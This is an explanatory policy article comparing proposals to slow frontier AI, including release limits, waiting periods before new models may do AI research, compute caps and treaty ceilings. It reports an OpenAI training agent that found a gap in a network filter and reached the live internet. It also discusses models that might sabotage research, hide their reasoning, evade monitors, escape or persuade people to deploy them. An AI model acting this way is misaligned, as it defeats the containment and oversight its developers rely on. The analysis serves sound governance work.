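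The second objection is misuse. The author thinks the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos is quite low and would have released Mythos soon after training. Anthropic's findings give some reason for more caution. In one exercise with Mythos 5, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. The same help could be useful to an attacker. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, and it released the model publicly only with restrictions on biology. Where such restrictions work, the risk of misuse is a stronger reason for safeguards at release than for a long delay.

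Release can also give a misaligned model new opportunities to cause harm. When Anthropic assessed Fable 5, it had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. Neither had been a concern while Mythos Preview had only a few users. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low. For a more capable and less trustworthy model, these opportunities would count against early release.

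Some supporters of release limits accept most of the criticism but defend the limits as a first step. A government that learns to delay a release may later be willing to delay internal use or training. The author finds this "very possible", depending on the circumstances, and asks people who hold this view to acknowledge it, at least to themselves. A release limit meant to lead to internal limits needs a way to get there, such as a duty to report internal models or a date for extending its scope. Without one, the gap between internal and released models keeps growing.

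The author opposes delays that affect only release. For models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, the author goes further and would have companies release them to the public before using them for that research. Some models may be too dangerous to release or to use for AI research, and the author adds that these may also be too dangerous to train, because a finished model could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

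## Waiting periods before a new model may be used for AI research

Between August and December 2026, several writers proposed rules that would require a company's researchers to keep using an older model for a set time before a newly finished model could start work on its successor. Amodei calls the idea "a control rod", after the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away. The phrase appears in Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

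The proposed waits range from 10 days to nine months. A rule also has to specify what starts the wait, what staff may and may not do during it, and who can change its length.

### Sixty to ninety days by law, fourteen by choice

Amodei lists a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for a law on frontier AI. A flat ban on using AI to improve AI would also prohibit routine work, such as filtering data or making chips more efficient. A waiting period would restrict the newest model rather than particular tasks, so staff could still use older models for this work.

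As Lifland quotes it, the rule applies to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", presumably greater than those of earlier models. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody may use that model to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could then lengthen the period "substantially", but Amodei does not suggest a power to shorten it. During the wait, the developer could still sell the model or use it for work unrelated to building AI.

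Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. It pledged that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in the mathematician Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Safety work can continue during this period with internal approval. Anthropic alone decides the length of the period and may extend it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

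Anthropic's pledge covers more models than the proposed law, because any advance of the frontier starts the waiting period, not just a significant one. But it restricts less research. Suppose a team uses a new model to filter dangerous material out of training data, and the cleaner data also makes the next model better at programming. Under the proposed law, a regulator could argue that the team had enhanced a future model's capabilities. The pledge allows the work because the team's aim was safety.

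Both waiting periods end on schedule even if the tests go badly. To deal with bad results, Amodei proposes a separate power for the government to block the training or internal deployment of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would make internal deployment depend mainly on a risk assessment from the start.

### A nine-month lag

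The AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait in August 2026. Under its deployment lag, only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. Nine months is the group's best guess. It presents the lag as one of four options for the US government, and recommends either the lag or minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, but not both.

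The lag applies to every model, so nobody has to decide whether a new one is significantly better than the last. It also covers assistance, which would include the coding tools researchers use all day. This would be a large and immediate change for a company used to working with its newest model.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the proposals are. If a company finishes a better model every *i* months and has to wait *w* months before using each one for research, its researchers work with a model that is roughly

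*w*/*i*

models behind the newest. Take a company that finishes one every two months. Under a 14-day wait, its researchers have the newest model more than three quarters of the time. A 60-day wait keeps them one model behind, a 90-day wait one or two behind, and a nine-month lag four or five behind. This explains why short waits buy limited delay. As Gould and Bostock put it, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

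By the same formula, a fixed wait has more effect when progress is faster. If the same company began finishing a model every month, the nine-month lag would put its researchers nine models behind. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because it considers fast takeoffs (periods in which AI rapidly improves by automating its own development) the most dangerous. The group also hopes that people who doubt AI will improve itself quickly could accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. That is a bit optimistic, because a sceptical company would still have to wait nine months for better programming tools, and it might care about that a good deal.

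The lag also delays the point at which the AI systems doing research are able to sabotage it or shape the next model to serve their own goals. It gives the company and its customers nine months to find a model's faults before the model may be used for research. But a model with known faults would become available for research after the same wait as a sound one. The AI Futures Project says that its simpler options, as a group, don't reward a company for choosing safer methods. It also says that a company that catches a model misbehaving should withdraw the model until it has a remedy.

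### How the public could get a model before the researchers

The AI Futures Project expects that the lag would probably reverse the usual order, so that the public would have each model before its developer could use it for AI research. For nine months after training ends, the company could sell its expensive new model but couldn't use it for its most valuable internal purpose. Every month without sales would cost it money, so it would probably finish its safety tests and launch the model well before the nine months were up.

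Past intervals suggest that the wait has to be long if the public is to get a new model before the company's researchers may use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before outsiders did. A nine-month wait would have given the public access three months before the company's researchers, while a 90-day wait would still have given the researchers access three months before the public. Fable 5 was released 15 weeks after the first internal use of Mythos Preview, so a 90-day wait would have ended before that release too. Of the proposed waits, only the nine-month one would have changed who came first in these two cases, assuming the companies had kept the same launch dates.

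However, a waiting period does not guarantee that the public gets a model before the company's AI researchers do. A company may keep a model off the market because it is too dangerous or too costly to run, and its researchers could still use it after nine months. This would have applied to Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never planned to release. The waiting period also covers only AI research, so staff could use the newest model for other work from the first day, before the public.

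Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. The rule sets no fixed waiting period, and a company that never releases a model can never use it to build another. Brinton is mainly concerned with openness. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the capability index in METR's report on the company. Brinton concedes that the rule would not control the pace of AI development on its own, but considers it clear and affordable for the companies.

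Brinton's rule would also give a company a new reason to hurry a release, because its own research would have to wait for the launch. The rule would need to define what counts as a released model. If the release of Fable 5 allowed Anthropic's researchers to use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, they would still have abilities that the public lacked.

### One model on a calendar

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. Before staff may use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer must file its hash with an auditor and then wait at least X calendar days. A hash is a short string computed from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the auditor can confirm which checkpoint the developer is using without holding a copy.

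A legislature would initially set X at 10 days and might later raise it to 90. The filing rule covers a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of capability are exempt. A developer that wrongly declares a family exempt would face a penalty, which the post does not specify.

Suppose a company's researchers use model A while the company trains its successor, B. On 1 March 2027 the company saves a checkpoint of B, finds it substantially more capable than A, and files its hash the same day. It files a second checkpoint on 6 March and the final one on 20 March, when training ends.

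| Checkpoint of B | Hash filed | Staff may use it if X is 10 | Staff may use it if X is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 March | 11 March | 30 May |
| Second | 6 March | 16 March | 4 June |
| Final | 20 March | 30 March | 18 June |

With X at 10, the researchers continue with A until 11 March while the safety team tests the first checkpoint of B. Then they may switch to that checkpoint, although B has had ten more days of training by then. They can switch to later checkpoints on 16 March and 30 March. If the testers find on 8 March that the first checkpoint hides errors in its code, the company can train the fault away, but the repaired version has a new hash and has to wait another ten days. With X at 90, the researchers don't get any version of B until ten weeks after its training ends.

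Filing early checkpoints therefore lets the company use some version of B sooner and gives testers an earlier look. The post also considers starting the clock at other points, such as the first checkpoint of a run or one "sufficiently similar" to the model that staff will use. If the clock started at the first checkpoint, most of the wait would pass during training, and with X at 10 the company in the example could use the finished model on the day it was ready. But testers would have examined earlier weights, not the finished model's, so they might miss a fault that appeared late in training.

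annawang gives a reason for raising X as models improve. More capable models may have problems that take longer to show up, such as those that arise when many copies work together, when a task goes on for a long time or when a model remembers earlier work. Ten days of testing can't cover the whole of a task that takes a month.

In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. The post gives the case of a developer that needs a newly repaired model to stop the harm another model is doing. Afterwards, the legislature or a standards body would decide whether the permission stands.

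### Why training continues during the wait

A stricter filing rule could have barred the company from training the next checkpoint until the current one's waiting period ended. annawang decided against this for two reasons.

Developers would file fewer checkpoints if each filing started a waiting period. A 60-day training run with a filing every ten days would take 110 days if each of the five filings before the last paused training for ten days. A company that filed only the finished model would avoid those pauses, but the safety team would then see one large jump in ability instead of six smaller ones.

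The second reason is what the post calls an algorithmic overhang. Researchers keep finding better training methods while a run is stopped. When training resumes, they can apply all of those methods at once, so the next model may improve more sharply than it would have without the pause. That would work against a rule meant to keep the steps between models small.

Letting training continue also carries risks. The filing rule does not limit how much stronger the next checkpoint may be, so a company can accumulate better and better models that its staff may not yet use. Someone could steal those models, and a model can misbehave during its own training. The rule also does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use, so a model could keep improving through reinforcement learning throughout the wait, though it could not help design its successor.

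### A moving ceiling and a fixed one

All of the rules above eventually let researchers move on to better models, whereas a freeze keeps the same ceiling until someone changes the rule. elifland and romeo compare both approaches with a cap on research compute.

Suppose that a company's best model scores 100 on some index today and that its models gain 2 points a month. If *c*(*t*) is the score of its best model after *t* months, a nine-month lag lets researchers use models up to

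*c*(*t* − 9),

while a freeze at today's level holds them at 100. On the first day, the lag forces them back to a model that scored 82. After nine months they may use today's model again, and after a year they may use one that scores 106. The freeze costs them nothing on the first day, but it becomes tighter than the lag after the ninth month and continues to tighten. (The example keeps the pace of progress constant, although either rule should slow it.)

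A lag therefore suits a government that wants progress to continue more slowly, with a ceiling that rises automatically. A freeze suits a government that considers some level of automated research too dangerous for now, but someone must later decide when to lift it, probably under heavy pressure from the companies. A lag also leaves the leading developer with the best research tools if each developer has to use its own older models, whereas a common freeze gives every developer that reaches the ceiling tools of about the same strength.

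elifland and romeo also allow a version of the lag based on capability instead of age, which would let a company replace an old model with a safer one of the same ability. It would also permit a new model that needed much less compute to run, so the company could run many more copies on the same chips. A freeze has the same gap, because it also limits how good each AI researcher is but not how many there are.

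A compute cap does limit the number. The post rates compute caps as about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, though it says this view could well change. Politics aside, it favors combining the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag or freeze has longer-term and structural benefits. It says the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is significantly more feasible.

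### Customers and contractors

A lag that covers only the developer's own use allows early public release, but it also creates a loophole. A company could sell its newest model to a contractor, who would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for its compute rules, and suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. An internal-only lag would need similar terms that also cover research results. Two rival developers could also get around the lag by using each other's newest models.

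A uniform rule closes these routes because it also covers outside users. A developer could comply by withholding the model from everyone until the wait ends, which delays public access. It could also sell the model but block requests for help with AI research, as Anthropic tries to do in Fable 5. Such filters make mistakes, and they would have to distinguish a rival laboratory's training code from a student's homework. The contractor route is hardly worth the trouble for a 14-day wait, but it could become an industry if the wait were nine months.

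### The exemption for safety research

All of these proposals let a company do some safety work with a model during the waiting period. The filing rule exempts only safety testing. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research in general, and Anthropic allows safety work that it has approved internally.

Testing has to be exempt, because otherwise the company would learn nothing during the wait. There are also good reasons to exempt monitoring and safety research. If a new model hides its reasoning in a new way, researchers need that model to study the problem. A company that sells the model during the wait also needs to monitor it, and an older model may not be able to interpret the newer one's behavior. Capable models could also help solve safety problems. The AI Futures Project values time late in AI development more than time early on, partly because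 the systems available by then will be useful for alignment and governance. A strict nine-month lag would prevent researchers from using the best of those systems for that work.

Safety research is hard to exempt because it often makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, came partly out of safety research and later helped to make ChatGPT a popular product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work, and points out that a regulator knows much less about a project than the company running it. Many teams would also start describing their projects as safety research if no other research could use the newest model.

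Even with honest labelling, a general exemption for safety research has a further problem, because it covers research done by the new model as well as research on it. One reason for the wait is to keep a model from influencing its successor before anyone knows whether to trust it. A misaligned model that helped to design its successor's safety tests could do more damage than one that helped to speed up the successor's training code. Research on the new model carries much less of this risk, and the filing rule's exemption is mostly limited to such research.

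For a compute cap, Larsen and Dean suggest counting any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. In their example, research and development with minimal effects on capabilities uses only 4 percent of a company's compute. Exempting only that kind of work from a waiting period would leave little room for abuse, but it would exclude a lot of useful safety research.

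Publication is another possible safeguard. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company reserve part of its compute for safety research, publish the code and results with limited exceptions, and do no safety research on the rest. The share might start at 5 percent and rise to 25 percent. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost while giving its competitors the benefits. But the company might keep its production code out of the experiments to protect its secrets, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details.

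The right exemption probably depends on the length of the wait. If the wait is 10 or 14 days, safety researchers lose little by being allowed only to test the new model, and such a narrow exemption is easier to police. They would lose a lot over nine months, so a broader exemption with compulsory publication makes more sense for a wait that long. Under either exemption, auditors would need to see how a company uses its chips, because staff could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored ones, as Lifland argues.

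### Whether 14 days is worth having

Anthropic's trial drew criticism within two days. The mathematician Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the pledge, he changed the 50 to 85.

If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that Anthropic can no longer stop, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic because there may be fewer than six generations left and the calculation assumes no progress during the waits. In practice, research would continue with the previous model, so the total delay would probably be less than 84 days. A simulation in Gould and Bostock estimates that a 14-day rule would cause a total delay of about five weeks.

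Häggström objects even more strongly to the conditions on the longer wait. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't adopt that length without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. The Straits Times also sees the gap between the two lengths as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month.

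Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step". In his view, even a limited delay keeps a company from immediately using a new model to develop the next generation. He is right, and the wait is an improvement on the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. But a company usually needs some days to test a new model and prepare it for its staff anyway. If that already takes a week or more, the pledge adds at most another week.

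Lifland wants a wait longer than 90 days but is less critical of the trial. He calls the 14 days "non-negligible" if Anthropic keeps to them throughout the takeoff, and also sees value in practising the technique. Anthropic will have to decide which models trigger the wait, block those models in the tools its researchers use, and decide on requests for safety exemptions. Each of these steps could go wrong, and it's better to find out how during a two-week wait than during a nine-month one imposed in a crisis. Amodei also believes other companies tend to copy responsible practices once one company has shown that they work, partly because job candidates ask for them.

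A trial of a two-week wait won't show whether Anthropic would keep to a three-month one, though. Researchers can delay work that needs the newest model by two weeks, but not by three months while a competitor's researchers have no such restriction. The trial could still be useful to lawmakers and other companies if Anthropic published which models had triggered the wait, which safety projects it had approved, and how often staff had broken the rule.

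## Limits on training runs and on computing power for research

Every waiting period begins after the model is finished, so for two weeks or nine months the company owns a better research tool than the one its staff may use. The rule fails if someone steals the model, if the model escapes, or if the company gives in and uses it. Some researchers and executives would therefore set limits earlier, on the training run that produces the model or on the computing power used to work out how to build it.

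Theft is the most widely shared of these worries. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state's intelligence services, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. A limit on training guards against this because weights can't be stolen before they have been trained.

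A company is also more tempted to use a model once it exists. It has already paid for the training, and competitors may use their own models while it leaves this one idle. Before training, the company still faces a large expense, and outsiders have time to object.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause

Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026 but postponed this by at least six weeks, to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary.

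Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model applies whether or not the company ever releases that model. Customers lose nothing for now because the current products remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

But smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic already has unreleased models to do it with. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), presents its record of pretraining progress, including three internal models from August, September and November. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), describes the November model as significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. The delay postpones the November model's successor but does not restrict use of the November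 model itself.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The two assessments are compatible, because delaying one training run by six weeks does not delay the company's other work by the same amount.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was shorter but covered more. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a trained model,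 and a model without tools cannot launch experiments or edit code. The pause therefore covered internal deployment as well as training, and stopped OpenAI from using its best models for most automated research.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The full halt seems to have lasted only about six of those days, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the wider decision to Friday 25 September. OpenAI's staff could still design experiments themselves and use weaker models. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

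Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A company that slows down alone also risks losing ground to its rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

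### A fixed step that Anthropic once used

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a more predictable rule. It required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts more efficient methods as extra computation. The company also had to test every three months, in case it had improved a model in other ways. It promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities.

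This was close to an increment limit on training. It applied in full to models that Anthropic never released, and it limited how far a model could advance between one round of tests and the next. It did not limit the total advance, because Anthropic could begin the next fourfold increase as soon as a model passed.

The second version, in October 2024, kept the factor of four as one of two triggers for a full assessment. The other was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally and relied more on regular risk reports and public safety goals. Reports on a fixed schedule are easier to plan, but models can advance much further between them when progress speeds up. Tests triggered by a fixed multiple of effective compute would then come closer together.

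### What a training limit should measure

A limit on the size of training runs has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and Anthropic's models show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The models below that threshold included some that advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reports. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped them.

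OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring what a model learns in pretraining instead of how much computation it uses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a test text of *N* tokens, its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁),

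where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A developer can measure loss during a run and stop before the limit, whether or not the model will be released.

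Pachocki expects new transformative abilities as log-perplexity falls from about 0.70 to 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity on a test set from the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of that size would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the earlier rate and would take about seven weeks at the later one.

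The measure captures gains in efficiency that a FLOP ceiling misses. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to raw compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing. Companies would first have to agree on how to calculate it. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so, as Davidmanheim points out, comparing loss per token directly would be misleading. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix that particular problem.

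#### Gains that come after pretraining

A harder problem is that models improve a great deal after pretraining. Kaplan praises Pachocki's proposal but objects that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, compares four OpenAI models by pretraining loss and by score on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

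Models such as o1 and o3 also do better when they reason for longer before answering. Some of their ability comes from the compute used to run them, which a limit on training does not cover. A company could comply with a pretraining limit, give an existing model more reinforcement learning and more time to think, and still have a much better AI researcher.

Kaplan raises two further problems with a pretraining limit. Developers could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to improve safety could therefore slow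 progress while making the models harder to trust.

Supporters of limits on pretraining can reply that this stage still drives much of the progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's figures as evidence against the common belief that pretraining has stopped producing gains. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on pretraining would therefore restrict an important source of progress, but not the only one.

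A rule can also cover more than one stage. Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These could work alongside the waiting period that Amodei proposes. OpenAI had already shown that a company can interrupt reinforcement learning too, by pausing it for two weeks that summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company also put its largest frontier run on hold.

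### Capping research instead of runs

A cap on research compute removes the need to decide which stage of training matters most. Larsen and Dean would let a company use at most 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research. The cap covers training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms, and generating or filtering data. It also covers internal inference that supports any of this work, such as a coding agent writing a training program.

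Some work for customers also counts toward the cap. The proposal's example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. Another 2 percent serves customers but produces data that the company trains on, so 66 percent would count. In a slower version of the same company, capabilities take 20 percent, serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and non-capabilities research and the classifiers that guard against misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent. The slower company would still have to cut a little further to comply with the proposed 15 percent cap.

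All the research compute used to develop a model counts towards the cap, even if the model is never released. The company may still build a much stronger model and keep it secret, but it has fewer chips for building that model and for running it as a researcher.

The cap does not limit how much progress the company gets from each chip. A model that designs better experiments would make the permitted 15 percent more productive, as would a method that lets the company run twice as many copies of the model. The company can also buy more chips. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, so if the company's total compute doubled every year, research would regain its original amount in a little over two years without breaking the rule. A cap meant to last longer would have to fall over time or limit the absolute amount of research compute.

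In August 2026, the AI Futures Project had proposed that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers, and either use at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish or donate that share to safety nonprofits. At most 5 percent would remain for capabilities research. The group assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, about as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to capabilities research. The effective limit is then about 10 percent, somewhat stricter than the 15 percent in the later proposal, which counts such mixed work as capabilities research.

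The minimum shares also require companies to put the freed compute to particular uses, whereas a cap lets them choose any other use or leave chips idle. Safe Superintelligence, for example, plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence. Under a 15 percent cap it would have to find another use for most of its chips or leave them idle, while a 70 percent minimum for customers would require it to start selling something. Either rule would affect the company far more than a limit on release.

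The AI Futures Project points out that a constant share provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the group thinks a slowdown is worth less. It would therefore have a government measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the shares. The group is confident that aggressive limits make sense once AI has fully automated programming, but its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner. They all support a moderate trial now, so that companies and auditors can learn how to run the system.

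Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would gain about a year if it began in January 2027. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

### Halts and treaty ceilings

The most restrictive version of a compute rule stops all capabilities research. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only for outside customers and leave the rest of their chips idle. This would rule out frontier training whether or not a company planned to release the next model. It would also rule out safety research that needs compute unless the government made an exception, which the group accepts would be hard to police.

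Even this leaves some room for progress. Companies might generate large amounts of training data before the pause and store it for later. Their researchers, working without AI or large experiments, could also keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

Lifland goes further and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

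A treaty could replace the temporary halt with a fixed ceiling on the size of training runs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs below these limits would be legal, but those above 10^22 FLOP would be monitored. Anyone who owns more than a small cluster of AI chips would have to keep the chips in facilities that inspectors could check.

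The ceiling is very low by current standards. GPT-4 took more than 20 times as much compute as it allows. The separate limit on later training partly answers the objection about reinforcement learning, because a company could not move all of a forbidden run into that stage. Internal models are not exempt, but people could keep using AI systems that already existed, and a company with a powerful unreleased model would presumably keep it.

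Better training methods are the main threat to a ceiling of this kind. If researchers learned to train a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP, the limit would permit it. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is much more intrusive than counting chips, because a researcher can develop an idea with a notebook and a small computer. The MIRI researchers thought their agreement would have been sufficient in 2025, but warned that technical progress could weaken it. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

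Amodei rejects a halt and disagrees with its supporters mainly about what the extra time is for. His September essay argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. Trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative and argues that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a long halt at today's level would eventually yield less, as researchers ran out of things to learn from existing models. Supporters of a halt would answer that researchers are nowhere near that point. They could also say that they want to avoid learning about a dangerous model by building it.

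### What happens when the limit ends

A limit may only postpone progress, which then arrives all at once. The AI Futures Project calls the compute that companies stop using for capabilities "dry tinder". If an agreement collapses after several years, its members can use a huge stock of chips for AI research and cause a very fast takeoff. The jump between models could then be larger than any the limit prevented.

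Lifting a cap on research compute could be worse than never having had one if the company has added many chips in the meantime, as a rough calculation shows. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to a square-root relation. If a government lifted a cap of 15 percent on the share of compute used for research, and a company went back to using 64 percent, its research would run about twice as fast as it had under the cap. With the same number of chips, that would only restore the original pace. If the company had quadrupled its chips while the cap was in place, its research would suddenly run at about twice the original pace.

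Another risk is the algorithmic overhang that annawang warned about, since Anthropic's January run can use every better method its researchers find during the delay. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the problems Anthropic sees in limiting pretraining alone. The risk is smaller under a cap on research compute, which also slows the experiments that produce better methods. The draft treaty goes further by banning much of that research, but if the treaty broke down, the chips would still be there.

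Governments could lift a limit in stages, for example by raising a cap by a few percentage points at a time, with tests in between. This works when a government chooses to end the limit, but a treaty may end because one party withdraws. For that case, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten both sides' chips if the agreement failed. The group considers this less important for a domestic limit, which would last about a year and leave less unused compute.

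The objection is strongest against long agreements that people expect to fail. It is weaker against a short limit that a company uses to improve its security or monitoring, because those improvements remain when training speeds up again. Anthropic's six-week delay will have been useful if its weights are harder to steal in January, even if the next model is as capable as it would have been without it.

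### Whether China would overtake

President Trump gave the most common objection in September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon reports that his reason was the country's lead over China. Trump had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts, but not to slow development.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because a halt would also slow Chinese companies, which make much of their progress by distilling American models and using American discoveries. On this estimate, the United States could pause for some months and resume before China overtook it. The group concludes that domestic limits can gain at most a year or so and that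 anything longer requires an agreement. Amodei puts the lead a little higher, at rarely more than six to 12 months.

Parrack argues that the main American advantage over China is compute, and that months of lead are the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. An American company could use some of its extra compute for safety and still match its rival's pace of research. The rest of the country's chips could run AI workers in the economy or the military. If China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, and China and an American company each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5. That is 17 times as much.

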